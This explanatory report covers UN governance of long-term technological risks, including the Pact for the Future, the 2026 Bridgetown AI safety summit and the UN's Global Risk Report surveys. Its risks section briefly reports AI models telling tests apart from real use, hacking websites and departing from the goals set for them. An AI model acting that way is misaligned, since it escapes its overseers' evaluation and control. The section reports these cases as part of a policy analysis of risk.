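# Global governance of long-term technological risks and the role of UN summits

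## Long-term technological risks and the powers of the United Nations

Global governance of long-term technological risks is the joint work of states, through treaties, international organisations and summits, to manage dangers from technology that none of them can manage alone. A long-term technological risk is one that arises from technology, is severe, crosses borders and could affect many future people, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome. This definition excludes a dam failure, because its damage is local, and an asteroid impact, because technology does not cause it. "Long-term" describes how far into the future the consequences reach, so the event itself could happen as soon as next year.

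Much of the debate about who should manage such risks has centred on the United Nations. In 2021 its Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a set of reforms in a report called *Our Common Agenda*. Governments took up some of them in the Pact for the Future, which they negotiated for a UN summit in September 2024. Two bodies promised in the Pact's annex on digital technology now operate: a scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) and a global dialogue among states. Other proposals have not been carried out. The newest dates from 23 November 2026, when Guterres closed the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados by calling on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. More governments now mention AI in their UN speeches, though this does not commit them to act. Amandeep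 Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches of September 2026, up from about 50 the year before and three in 2017.

### The risks

The clearest example with AI is loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the first AI summit in 2023, classes this as a malfunction, separate from deliberate misuse and wider social disruption. It also found that testing models before release has become harder because they more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Gill cited recent incidents, in which AI models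 hacked into websites and departed from the goals people had set them, as the reason for the Bridgetown summit. Those incidents are evidence that systems can act outside their instructions, but they are far from evidence that a system could permanently escape all control.

An engineered pathogen is a virus or bacterium that someone has built or altered, for instance to spread more easily or kill more of those it infects. COVID-19 showed how little borders slow the spread of a pathogen. AI can also add to the risk from engineered pathogens. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the AI models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

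Nuclear weapons are the oldest of these risks. A large nuclear war would bring fallout and hunger to countries not involved in it. Adam Day (2024) writes in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’ Our Global Governance System*, a paper for the United Nations University, that scientists thought there was some chance the first bomb test in 1945 would ignite the atmosphere, but went ahead. The fear was groundless, but one government had made the decision for everyone.

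Day cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a one-in-six chance that a catastrophe will end humanity within a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. The two estimates concern different outcomes, since a civilisation can fall without the species dying out. Neither is a measurement, because extinction has no past cases from which to compute a frequency, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised both Ord's calculation and his general approach. But even a much lower probability would justify taking the risks seriously, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is, in expectation, eight million deaths. The lack of evidence does make it harder to choose a remedy. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work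 if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

### Why states acting alone do too little

If one state pays to make a global catastrophe less likely, every other state becomes safer too, whether or not it paid, and one state's safety does not reduce another's. Economists call a good with these properties a public good. Day argues that governing risks to human survival is a global public good.

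Suppose that a network of laboratories that watches for new pathogens costs 10 billion dollars and lowers the expected damage from pandemics by 200 billion dollars worldwide. A state that receives 2 per cent of the benefit gains 4 billion, so it loses 6 billion if it pays for the network alone. A finance ministry that counts only national gains will turn the network down, although the world as a whole would be 190 billion better off. In general, if a measure costs *c* and brings the world a benefit *B*, of which the state receives a share *s*, the measure is worth having when *B* > *c*, but the state gains by paying for it alone only when *sB* > *c*. With a share of 2 per cent, the state will fund alone only measures that return more than fifty times their cost.

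If states share the cost in proportion to their benefits, contributing is worthwhile for the state in this example, which pays 200 million dollars and receives benefits worth 4 billion. But if the others would go ahead without its contribution, it would gain more by paying nothing. Every state has the same incentive, which is known as the free-rider problem.

This reasoning applies less well to large states. One that receives a quarter of the benefit gains 50 billion dollars from a measure that costs 10 billion, so it should pay for the measure out of self-interest. Rivalry can change that. Suppose the measure is a slower schedule for releasing AI models, with the same cost and benefit, but it also gives a competitor an advantage worth 60 billion at the state's expense. The state now loses 20 billion by acting alone, while the world's total is unchanged because the competitor gains what the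 state gives up. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), an Australian minister said that competitive pressures that reward capability more than safety are one reason why institutions are likely to underinvest in reducing extinction risk. The speech also lists "intergenerational externalities", the effects of present decisions on people who come later and have no say in them. The example above doesn't count those people. Day points out that governments answer to voters, and neither children nor the unborn vote. He adds that human judgement is flawed, since people favour the present, judge risks by what they have lived through, and cannot care a thousand times more about a harm a thousand times larger.

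Some protections work only if every state takes part, because one careless laboratory can undo the precautions of all the others. Money alone may not secure these protections, since the weakest participants often lack the means. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Gill cited a count of 500 computer-incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

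Companies face the same incentives as states. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) treats preparedness for AI failures as a public good, because the benefits spread widely while the burden falls on whichever developer slows down, narrows its release or pays for standby capacity. It argues that developers will resist this burden unless they see the rules as fair and as binding on their competitors too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, looks for areas where rivals can still cooperate. Boeing and Airbus share safety information because it gives neither much of an edge, and the scientists expect the same of some methods for evaluating AI risks and for verifying from outside that commitments are being kept. This is a persuasive case for sharing, but it leaves open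 who would pay for the research, since companies have little reason to fund work that gives them no edge.

An argument for cooperation does not by itself justify a role for the United Nations. Day himself, with the 2023 climate talks in mind, thinks that "our reliance on collective action is just not good enough". How much the UN can add depends on the legal powers of its organs.

### Who can do what at the United Nations

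The UN's powers come from its 1945 Charter, a treaty based on the sovereign equality of its member states. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of any state, except when the Security Council is enforcing the peace. How a country licenses its AI companies would ordinarily be a domestic matter.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss any subject within the Charter's scope and make recommendations on it, but it may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is handling. Recommendations on peace and security, and decisions on the budget, need two-thirds of the members present and voting; most other questions need a simple majority. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, most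 resolutions pass by consensus after informal negotiation, which gives a government that holds out more influence over the wording than its single vote would.

Votes in the General Assembly are not allocated according to who builds the technology. The United States and China together hold two of the 193 votes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.

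The Assembly does have real power over the UN itself. It approves the budget, divides expenses among the members and creates subsidiary bodies. It could therefore set up the scientific panel and the dialogue on AI by resolution, without a treaty. A majority of members, 97 states, can also require a special session.

Five of the Security Council's 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which sets it apart from the UN's other political organs. To use its strongest powers, the Council first determines under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications, and if those are inadequate it may authorise military action. The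 Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so its text does not prevent the Council from treating a pathogen or an AI system as one.

A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes and no vote against it by a permanent member. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that procedural decisions need only the nine votes. A permanent member therefore cannot veto a procedural step such as putting AI on the agenda, but it can block any duty that might follow. When a veto paralyses the Council, the General Assembly may take up the matter under the 1950 "Uniting for peace" resolution, but it can only make recommendations.

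The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff but cannot order states to act. Article 99 of the UN Charter allows him to bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace, and his office gives him an audience when he publishes reports, makes proposals or convenes meetings. This allowed Guterres to co-host the Bridgetown summit with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. States will decide whether to do what he asked for there, and he leaves office at the end of December 2026.

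Specialised agencies do much of the UN's technical work. The Congressional Research Service (2021) counts 15 of them, each a legally independent organisation with its own constitution, members and budget. They include the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs a yearly AI summit in Geneva. The Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 elected states, coordinates the agencies through consultation and recommendations, but neither it nor the General Assembly can give them orders. Under Article 59 of the UN Charter, the UN can start negotiations to create a new agency, and the states concerned then agree on a founding treaty.

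Two other organs matter less here. The International Court of Justice decides legal disputes between states and gives advisory opinions when the General Assembly or the Security Council asks. The Trusteeship Council once supervised territories on their way to self-government but has no territories left to supervise, and some reformers would like to make it responsible for the interests of future generations. Giving it such a task would probably mean amending the Charter, which requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council.

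### Binding and non-binding texts

A rule might bar companies from releasing an AI model above a stated level of ability until an outside body has tested it. Its effect on a government would depend on the kind of text that contains it.

A resolution is a formal decision of a UN organ, and its force depends on which organ adopted it. A rule on technological risks would be only a request if the General Assembly adopted it, and a state could ignore it without breaking any law. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, argues that Assembly resolutions still carry the weight of world opinion and can move governments to act. The Security Council could make the same rule binding on all 193 UN members.

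A declaration sets out principles. States often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and not taking on duties, and the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* gives the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development as an example. But the title alone does not determine whether a declaration is binding, so lawyers look at what the parties intended. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, and parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding in 1948, may since have become binding as customary law.

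The word "framework" causes the most confusion because diplomats use it in two senses. A framework treaty binds its parties to general aims and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. States used this approach to protect the ozone layer, adopting a convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. A treaty on testing AI models could likewise set out the principle and leave a protocol to define the level of ability that triggers a test. The AI Risk Management Framework that Guterres proposed at Bridgetown fits only the looser, political sense of the word. According to Head Topics, Gill described it as a structure within which countries would build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* noted the next day that the summit's closing statement was a political appeal by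 the two hosts, not an agreement between states.

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or with international organisations, that the parties intend to be binding under international law. Usually, negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. The General Assembly can also adopt the text, as it did with the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989, but its vote does not oblige any state to ratify it. A treaty on testing would therefore bind only the states that joined it. The free rider in the earlier example could stay out, save the cost and still enjoy most of the safety, unless the members found a way to put it at a disadvantage for staying out.

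Most forums that now deal with AI produce reports, discussion or political statements.

| Forum | Host | Membership | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN | 40 experts from all UN regions | Annual reports and shorter briefs, without policy recommendations |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN | All 193 member states, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | Discussion |
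| AI summit series (since Bletchley Park, 2023) | A different government each time | Governments and others that the host invites | Political declarations |
| Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety | UN Secretary-General and Barbados | Invited officials, companies and experts | Call to action by the hosts |
| G7, including its Hiroshima AI Process | Rotating presidency (France in 2026) | Seven advanced economies and the EU | Leaders' declarations; a reporting framework for AI developers |
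| AI for Good Global Summit | ITU, with Switzerland | Governments, UN agencies, companies and researchers | Workshops and technical work on testing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 29 signatory states | Founding agreement |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories | Non-binding declaration on technology supply chains |

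## How a UN summit works and what past summits produced

A UN summit brings heads of state or government together under a mandate from the General Assembly. It usually ends with an outcome document that diplomats have negotiated beforehand. Despite its name, the Bridgetown meeting was not a UN summit, because the Assembly gave it no mandate. When a Secretary-General co-hosts a meeting without a mandate, only his co-host's government has to agree to the wording. He can therefore move fast and speak plainly, but the wording commits no other government.

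The General Assembly opens a regular session every September. The Security Council or a majority of members can also call a special session, which usually deals with a single subject, such as disarmament in 1978 or drugs in 2016. A special session is also a summit if enough leaders attend.

A high-level meeting is more modest than a summit and often lasts a single day within the regular session. United Nations' *Breakthrough in global governance marks High-Level Week* (2024) lists the meetings held in New York that September, including a summit, the annual General Debate, and high-level meetings on sea-level rise, drug-resistant infections and nuclear disarmament. The drafting process is similar for meetings of every rank. For a 2021 high-level meeting on racism, Portugal and South Africa led the consultations, and a letter from United Nations (2021) gave governments two days to object to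 the draft rules. On a matter such as AI, the resulting text is a recommendation whatever the meeting is called. A summit differs in having higher-ranking participants and years of preparation.

### Getting a mandate

The Summit of the Future, held in September 2024, is the most recent large summit and the most important for AI. Like many summits, it began with a report. In September 2020, at an online meeting for the UN's 75th anniversary, governments asked Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He launched the resulting report, *Our Common Agenda*, at the General Assembly on 10 September 2021. Democracy Without Borders (2022) counted more than eighty recommendations in it.

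Some of the UN's proposals went further than expected. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, written for the effective altruism movement, finm and ab (2021) highlighted an envoy for future generations, an Emergency Platform for global crises, and a digital compact that would cover AI regulation. They also warned that none of these proposals had even a draft resolution behind it, and that ambitious talk in diplomacy usually comes to nothing.

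The Secretary-General can choose the starting point by issuing a report. The Assembly's first step is then to adopt a "modalities" resolution, which sets the summit's rules. Guterres had suggested holding the summit in September 2023, but the Assembly took a year to adopt the resolution and set the date for 22 and 23 September 2024.

The UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022) set detailed rules for the summit, including a five-minute limit on national leaders' speeches. Campaign groups, universities and companies without official standing at the UN could attend only if they were on a list to which any member state could object. The Secretariat had to support the summit "within existing resources", with no new money from the Assembly. Most important, governments would agree "in advance by consensus" on a single outcome document, called "A Pact for the Future".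 That clause appears to give each of the 193 members a veto, though the strength of that veto became clear only on the morning of the summit.

The rulebook did not set the summit's topics, and diplomats spent most of 2023 settling them. In August, the ambassadors in charge circulated a list of 24 elements for the Pact. Governments objected to six of them, according to the ambassadors' letter in United Nations (2023). On 1 September, two years after the launch of the report, the Assembly adopted a decision on the scope without a vote. IISD's *UNGA Decides on Elements for a Pact for the Future* (2023), from a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists the agreed parts as an introduction and five chapters: development and its financing, peace and security, science and digital cooperation, youth and future generations, and global governance.

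### Drafts and silence

The Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to run the negotiation as co-facilitators. Governments say what they want, and the co-facilitators decide what goes into the next draft. Germany and Namibia led the work on the Pact. Sweden and Zambia handled the Global Digital Compact, the annex that contains the commitments on AI, and Jamaica and the Netherlands handled a second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations.

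The first full text is called a "zero draft" because no government has yet accepted any of it. Delegations comment on it in rounds called readings, and the co-facilitators respond with a revised version. The Pact went through five revisions. The third had 60 numbered actions (United Nations, *Preparatory Process for the Summit of the Future*, 2024), and the final text had 56.

When the co-facilitators think they are close to agreement, they put the draft under a silence procedure. They circulate it with a deadline, and if no government objects in time, the text stands. If a government objects, or "breaks silence", negotiation reopens on the disputed paragraphs. The procedure saves weeks of meetings and makes it easy for lukewarm governments to accept a text, because they need only do nothing. It also lets a single determined government keep the talks open.

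Delegations objected to all three texts under the silence procedure in the summer of 2024. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) reports that several delegations objected to the Compact in July, that others objected to 20 paragraphs of the Declaration in August, and that the Pact failed in early September. The co-facilitators then produced a fourth revision, which they called "the most ambitious and balanced text possible". The new Assembly president, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, circulated it with a deadline of 5 p.m. on 16 September, six days before the summit (Yang, 2024).

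The fifth revision also failed. According to Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024), Pakistan broke silence for a "Like Minded Group" of 16 states, including China, Russia, Iran and Egypt, that objected to three paragraphs. These covered the principle that richer countries should carry more of the burden of sustainable development, the restructuring of government debt, and money for development and climate. None was about AI, but the fate of an AI text in the annex depended on the outcome.

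On 20 September Yang circulated a final version anyway. He wrote in his covering letter that he had met many governments over the previous days and that their overwhelming message was support (Yang, 2024). By then, he was judging consensus by his own impression of governments' views.

### The vote on Russia's amendment

Guterres had three speeches ready when the Assembly met on the Sunday morning, one for adoption, one for rejection and one for an unclear result, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told the Assembly that it had nothing to adopt, because its own rules required consensus in advance and several delegations had objected. He asked for more negotiation and, failing that, proposed an amendment that repeated, almost word for word, the Charter's ban on UN intervention in states' domestic affairs.

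Restating the ban in a text on AI or human rights would give governments a sentence to quote whenever they wanted to keep the UN out, even though every member already accepted the ban by joining. The amendment also stressed that decisions between governments come first, which would in effect have played down the role of civil society and companies (United Nations, 2024).

Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Under rule 74 of the Assembly's procedure, two more speakers may support such a motion and two may oppose it, after which members vote immediately. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), gives 143 votes for the motion, seven against and 15 abstentions. The countries it lists match those totals, and the other 28 members are not listed. Swissinfo instead reported 15 votes against and seven abstentions.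 *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) described the 143 as votes against the amendment, but the Assembly voted only on whether to consider it.

Of the 16 states in the group that had broken silence on the fifth revision, only four (Russia, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria) voted against the motion. Seven abstained, including China and Pakistan. Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe voted for it. Eritrea and Venezuela do not appear in the voting record, although Venezuela had just spoken against the motion. The comparison is rough because the two disputes had different subjects, but it suggests that governments are far more willing to hold up a paragraph in a negotiation than to vote publicly in a small minority against the African Group.

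Russia had a case about the procedure under the letter of the rules, because the final text had not gained consensus in advance. Its larger claim, that there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations", is harder to accept because the text had gone through three readings and five revisions. Vershinin complained that delegations had never sat at one table and worked through the text paragraph by paragraph. But 193 governments can hardly draft a long document that way, and the rules had provided for co-facilitators from the start.

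Yang then asked whether he could assume that the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact. No state called for a vote, which is all that consensus means at the UN, and the Pact became resolution 79/1. Russia had already said it would dissociate itself from parts of the text, including those on disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations, and Argentina later distanced itself too.

### Follow-up, and the 58 months

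An outcome document mostly contains promises to set things up, so more work follows its adoption. In the Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but did not say how either would work. Before the Assembly adopted the text, a UN official told it that some requests in the Pact would cost 1.5 to 1.8 million dollars in 2025. He could not estimate the cost of the paragraph containing the panel and the dialogue because their details were still undecided. The Assembly created both through a further resolution in August 2025.

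The dates, with the months counted from *Our Common Agenda*, run as follows.

| Date | Step | Months since the report |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Guterres launches *Our Common Agenda* | 0 |
| September 2022 | Assembly adopts the rules for the summit | 12 |
| September 2023 | Assembly decides what the Pact will cover | 24 |
| January 2024 | Zero draft of the Pact | 28 |
| May to August 2024 | First three revisions | 32 to 35 |
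| September 2024 | Last two revisions; adoption of the Pact | 36 |
| August 2025 | Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | 47 |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 58 |

The period from the report in September 2021 to the dialogue in July 2026 is 58 months. That somewhat overstates how long it took to set up the dialogue, since the report had asked for a digital compact covering AI, not a dialogue of this kind. Counted from the Pact, it took 22 months. The longer figure is still the better guide for anyone who wants to use a summit to deal with a new technology, because a new summit would have to start from scratch. The technology also changed during the process. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 14 months after the report came out and before governments had agreed on the Pact's chapters. Leaders adopted the Pact 22 months after that release.

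The last step is review. The Assembly will review one annex, the Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, and the other, the Declaration, in the following session (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024, *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment*). At a review, governments compare their progress and often adopt another text. They cannot penalise anyone for falling short, and outsiders do much of the checking between reviews. In February 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, credited civil society groups with much of the research and monitoring, in remarks that the Global Governance Innovation Network's *Pact Innovation Forum* reproduces.

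### What a summit adds to ordinary diplomacy

One reason to hold a summit is that it gives diplomats in New York, who negotiate all year round, a deadline. The co-facilitators took nearly six months to get from the zero draft to the second revision, then produced three more revisions in about the last four weeks before leaders arrived. Without a deadline, the Like Minded Group and its opponents could have argued about debt for years.

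Heads of state and government can change the instructions their ambassadors work from, so they can make concessions that an ambassador may have no power to make. About 100 of them spoke at the Summit of the Future. It is unclear whether any of them personally resolved a dispute over the text, since the hard bargaining took place in private, but the prospect of leaders going home without a Pact put pressure on everyone to agree.

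A summit also allows package deals. The Pact covers hunger, nuclear weapons, outer space, the Security Council and the World Bank, among many other subjects. A country with no AI industry may not care much about a scientific panel, but it can accept one in a document that also addresses its debts. It would have less reason to agree in a separate negotiation on AI. However, a dispute over one part of a package can hold up the rest. Yang's predecessor, Dennis Francis, handed him an unfinished Declaration because changes in the Pact might affect its wording, and a quarrel over climate finance nearly blocked commitments on AI that almost no one still disputed.

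The search for consensus weakens texts because words that every government can accept tend to be vague. Guterres had asked for a special envoy for future generations. In the Declaration, governments took note of the proposal, which in UN language means that they acknowledged it without committing to anything. The Kyiv Post reported that references to the move away from fossil fuels disappeared from the draft Pact and later returned. In the same story, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group said that the text had some "good ideas" but was not the "revolutionary document" Guterres had wanted. Barbara Adams of Global Policy Forum thought that it "barely scratched the surface" of global economic governance. Vershinin called it a declaration, "and a very vague one at that", and he was right that it creates no new legal obligations.

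Gowan's verdict seems about right for the Pact as a whole, but it is less fair to the part on AI, which produced two new bodies. These bodies discuss and report, however, and a government can take part in both without changing anything at home.

### What earlier meetings left behind

Enough time has passed to see the results of four earlier meetings. The first was a special session, the next two were world conferences, and the last was a summit of the General Assembly.

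| Meeting | What survived | What governments could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on disarmament, 1978 | A negotiating forum in Geneva, now the Conference on Disarmament | When, or whether, the nuclear powers would disarm |
| Earth Summit, Rio de Janeiro, 1992 | Treaties on climate change and biodiversity | Who would pay |
| World Summit on the Information Society, Geneva 2003 and Tunis 2005 | The Internet Governance Forum | Who should oversee the internet's system of names and addresses |
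| World Summit, New York, 2005 | The Human Rights Council, the Peacebuilding Commission and the "responsibility to protect" | Enlargement of the Security Council; disarmament |

The 1978 session is the closest of the four to a meeting on a dangerous technology. Governments adopted its Final Document by consensus, but never carried out the disarmament programme it set out alongside its principles. The negotiating forum created by the session completed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and drafted most of the treaty banning nuclear tests. India blocked consensus on the test ban in 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly. The forum has not produced a treaty since, because any member can stop it from starting work. Two further special sessions on disarmament, in 1982 and 1988, ended without a substantive agreement.

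Rio has the strongest record, though separate committees, not the summit itself, wrote its two treaties. Talks on the climate treaty began in February 1991 and finished in May 1992, a few weeks before leaders arrived to sign it, and they probably would not have ended so soon without the summit's date. Rio also produced Agenda 21, a long plan for sustainable development. Its drafters put the cost in developing countries at more than 600 billion dollars a year, of which about 125 billion was to come from abroad as grants or cheap loans. That money did not come, and over the next five years foreign aid fell from about 0.33 per cent of donors' national income to less than 0.25 per cent.

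At the meetings on the information society, many governments wanted to end the special role of the United States in overseeing the internet's naming system. They could not agree on an alternative and instead created the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and campaigners meet every year but make no binding decisions. The United States gave up its role in 2016, on terms it chose. The General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025. It is the closest precedent for the Global Dialogue on AI.

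A few weeks before the 2005 World Summit, the new American ambassador, John Bolton, asked for hundreds of changes to the draft, which did more damage than Russia's late intervention in 2024. Negotiators saved most of the text but dropped the section on disarmament. The final text included the principle that states have a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, and that the Security Council may step in when a state fails to do so. The Council drew on this language when it authorised force in Libya in 2011, but vetoes kept it from taking comparable action over Syria. Leaders also agreed to remove references to the idle Trusteeship Council from the Charter, but more than twenty years later no one has carried the amendment through.

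Most of the summit outcomes that survived were either institutions the General Assembly could set up by its own vote or treaties that other negotiators had nearly finished. The promises that failed depended on money, amending the UN Charter or the consent of a powerful state. Judging by this record, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue have a good chance of lasting. There is much less reason to expect them to lead to limits on AI developers, which would need the consent of the states where the developers are based.

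### Whether conferences change what states do

It is hard to know whether a conference changed a government's behaviour, because governments that sign a strong text may have meant to act anyway. Peter Haas argued in *UN Conferences and Constructivist Governance of the Environment* (2002) that conferences have mainly indirect effects. They put subjects on national agendas, spread information and give officials a reason to reorganise their ministries. This is plausible but difficult to disprove, since almost any later policy can count as an indirect effect.

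In *Transnational Networks and Policy Diffusion* (2001), Jacqui True and Michael Mintrom studied 157 countries from 1975 to 1998 to find out what led governments to set up offices to bring women's interests into policy. Conditions at home were part of the explanation, and so were links with the international women's movement, which had grown up largely around the UN's conferences on women. This suggests that a conference can matter by bringing together campaigners who then press their own governments. The study did not measure whether the new offices improved women's lives.

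The largest review concerns the Sustainable Development Goals, which leaders adopted at a UN summit in 2015. *Scientific Evidence on the Political Impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Frank Biermann and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 3,000 studies and found that the goals had changed how governments and others talk about development but had rarely led to new laws or shifts in spending.

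Binding agreements are not necessarily more effective than non-binding ones. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) combined 224 studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to help. A General Assembly summit cannot provide these by itself, but it could start negotiations on a treaty that includes them, as long as the states with the most to lose from enforcement agreed to join.

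## Risk forecasting and a voice for future generations

Governments may neglect a danger because they did not foresee it or because the people it threatens have no vote. Five proposals in *Our Common Agenda* addressed these problems. A Global Risk Report and a Futures Lab would improve the UN's forecasting. A declaration, a special envoy and a new task for the idle Trusteeship Council would give people not yet born some standing at the UN. Guterres distinguished "future generations" from today's young people, as Toby Ord, one of the outside experts who contributed to the report, had urged. As finm and ab read the report, it looks ahead to about 2100 and uses the term for people born later this century.

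| Proposal | Task | Who does the work | Summit of September 2024 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Report | Tell governments which global risks lie ahead | The Secretary-General's office | Survey finished, report not yet published | Two editions |
| Futures Lab | Study trends and the long-term effects of policies | UN foresight staff and outside experts | Network already formed | Has built scenarios for the first Global Risk Report |
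| Declaration on Future Generations | Set out what states owe to later generations | Governments | Adopted, as an annex to the Pact | Awaits its first review, in the session that opens in September 2028 |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Speak for future people within the UN | One senior official with a small staff | States "take note" of the idea | On hold, with no known appointment |
| Repurposed Trusteeship Council | Advise on long-term risks and shared resources | Member states | No new task | Idle |

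### An opinion survey of global risks

finm and ab thought the Global Risk Report might resemble the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess published research. The UN built an opinion survey instead, which IISD says the Secretary-General's Executive Office guided. A survey is quicker than a scientific assessment, and Guterres has published two editions in the time he had originally allowed for one. The first was late all the same. In a note on the survey, the United Nations (2024) promised to launch the report before the September summit, but it came out only after leaders had adopted the Pact.

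The first edition began with more than 100 risks taken from over 40 existing reports (United Nations, 2024). Researchers at the University of Denver estimated each risk's likelihood of occurring by 2050 and its effects, and UN officials settled on a list of 28. The survey then ran online from February to May 2024. After removing duplicates and responses that were too incomplete to use, the UN had 1,111 responses from 136 countries. Risk specialists and academics were the largest group, with 436 respondents, and civil society organisations supplied 387. Only 83 were official respondents from member states. Europe and North America accounted for 46 per cent of responses, while Central and Southern Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's people, accounted for 7 per cent.

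Respondents rated each risk from 1 to 7 for how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, and again for how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score. It does not give the formula, but the scores range from 23.4 to 37.2, which is consistent with multiplying the two ratings, where the maximum would be 49. Inaction on climate change ranked first. AI and other frontier technologies ranked 17th with 31.0, only 1.3 points behind the risk in 11th place, so a slight shift of opinion could move AI several places.

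This method suits familiar dangers better than extreme ones. Suppose a respondent gives an accident that would end humanity a 2 for likelihood and a 7 for severity. If the UN multiplies the ratings, the accident scores 14, while pollution rated 6 on both counts scores 36. Because the scale stops at 7, a severe enough recession could also get the same severity rating as the accident. The survey's definition of AI risk gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples but does not mention losing control of a system, and cybersecurity is a separate item. A respondent who thinks AI could cause human extinction and one who worries about biased hiring software might therefore tick the same box.

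The questions on preparedness covered multilateral institutions in general, including bodies outside the UN. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen risks, so about 200 people at most rated any one risk. They scored the institutions from 1 to 7 on spotting the risk early, making it less likely, and limiting the damage. Across all risks, the average was 4.7 for early spotting and 4.1 for each of the other two. For AI, the scores were 4.2, 4.0 and 4.1. The largest share of respondents, 42 per cent, expected AI to do serious harm within one to seven years, more than for any other risk.

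These figures cast some doubt on the value of more forecasting. Respondents rated institutions better at identifying risks than at reducing them, and they named weak coordination and a lack of political consensus as barriers far more often than a lack of data. AI is a partial exception, since institutions scored almost as poorly on identifying its risks as on reducing them. The case for better forecasting is therefore stronger for AI than for climate change, where institutions scored 5.5 on identification and governments have had decades of warnings.

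### What changed by 2026

For the second edition, the UN surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries between 19 February and 24 April 2026 and published the results on 15 September. The UN reports a sharp rise in concern about AI and about the concentration of power that technology makes possible. *तिसऱ्या महायुद्धाची भीती वाढतेय; युद्धापेक्षाही जगासमोर कोणते मोठे संकट?*, an article in the Indian newspaper Sakal, puts AI 11th in importance. That is six places higher than in 2024, but scores in the first survey were so close that the rank alone is weak evidence of how far opinion moved.

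The next table shows how the four technological risks ranked among the 28, with first place meaning most important or best prepared. The 2026 figures come from Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

| Risk | Importance, 2024 | Preparedness, 2024 | Preparedness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14th | 27th | 26th |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17th | 21st | 24th |
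| Power concentration through technology | 19th | 23rd | 22nd |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26th | 22nd | 27th |

Respondents now think institutions are less prepared for technological risks than for any other group of risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* also reports that respondents again thought institutions were better at detecting risks than at reducing them, and that 86 per cent considered funding for prevention inadequate.

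Most of the news coverage was about war, which rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to strike. Respondents still rated inaction on climate change as more important than war, although allAfrica titled its article *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*.

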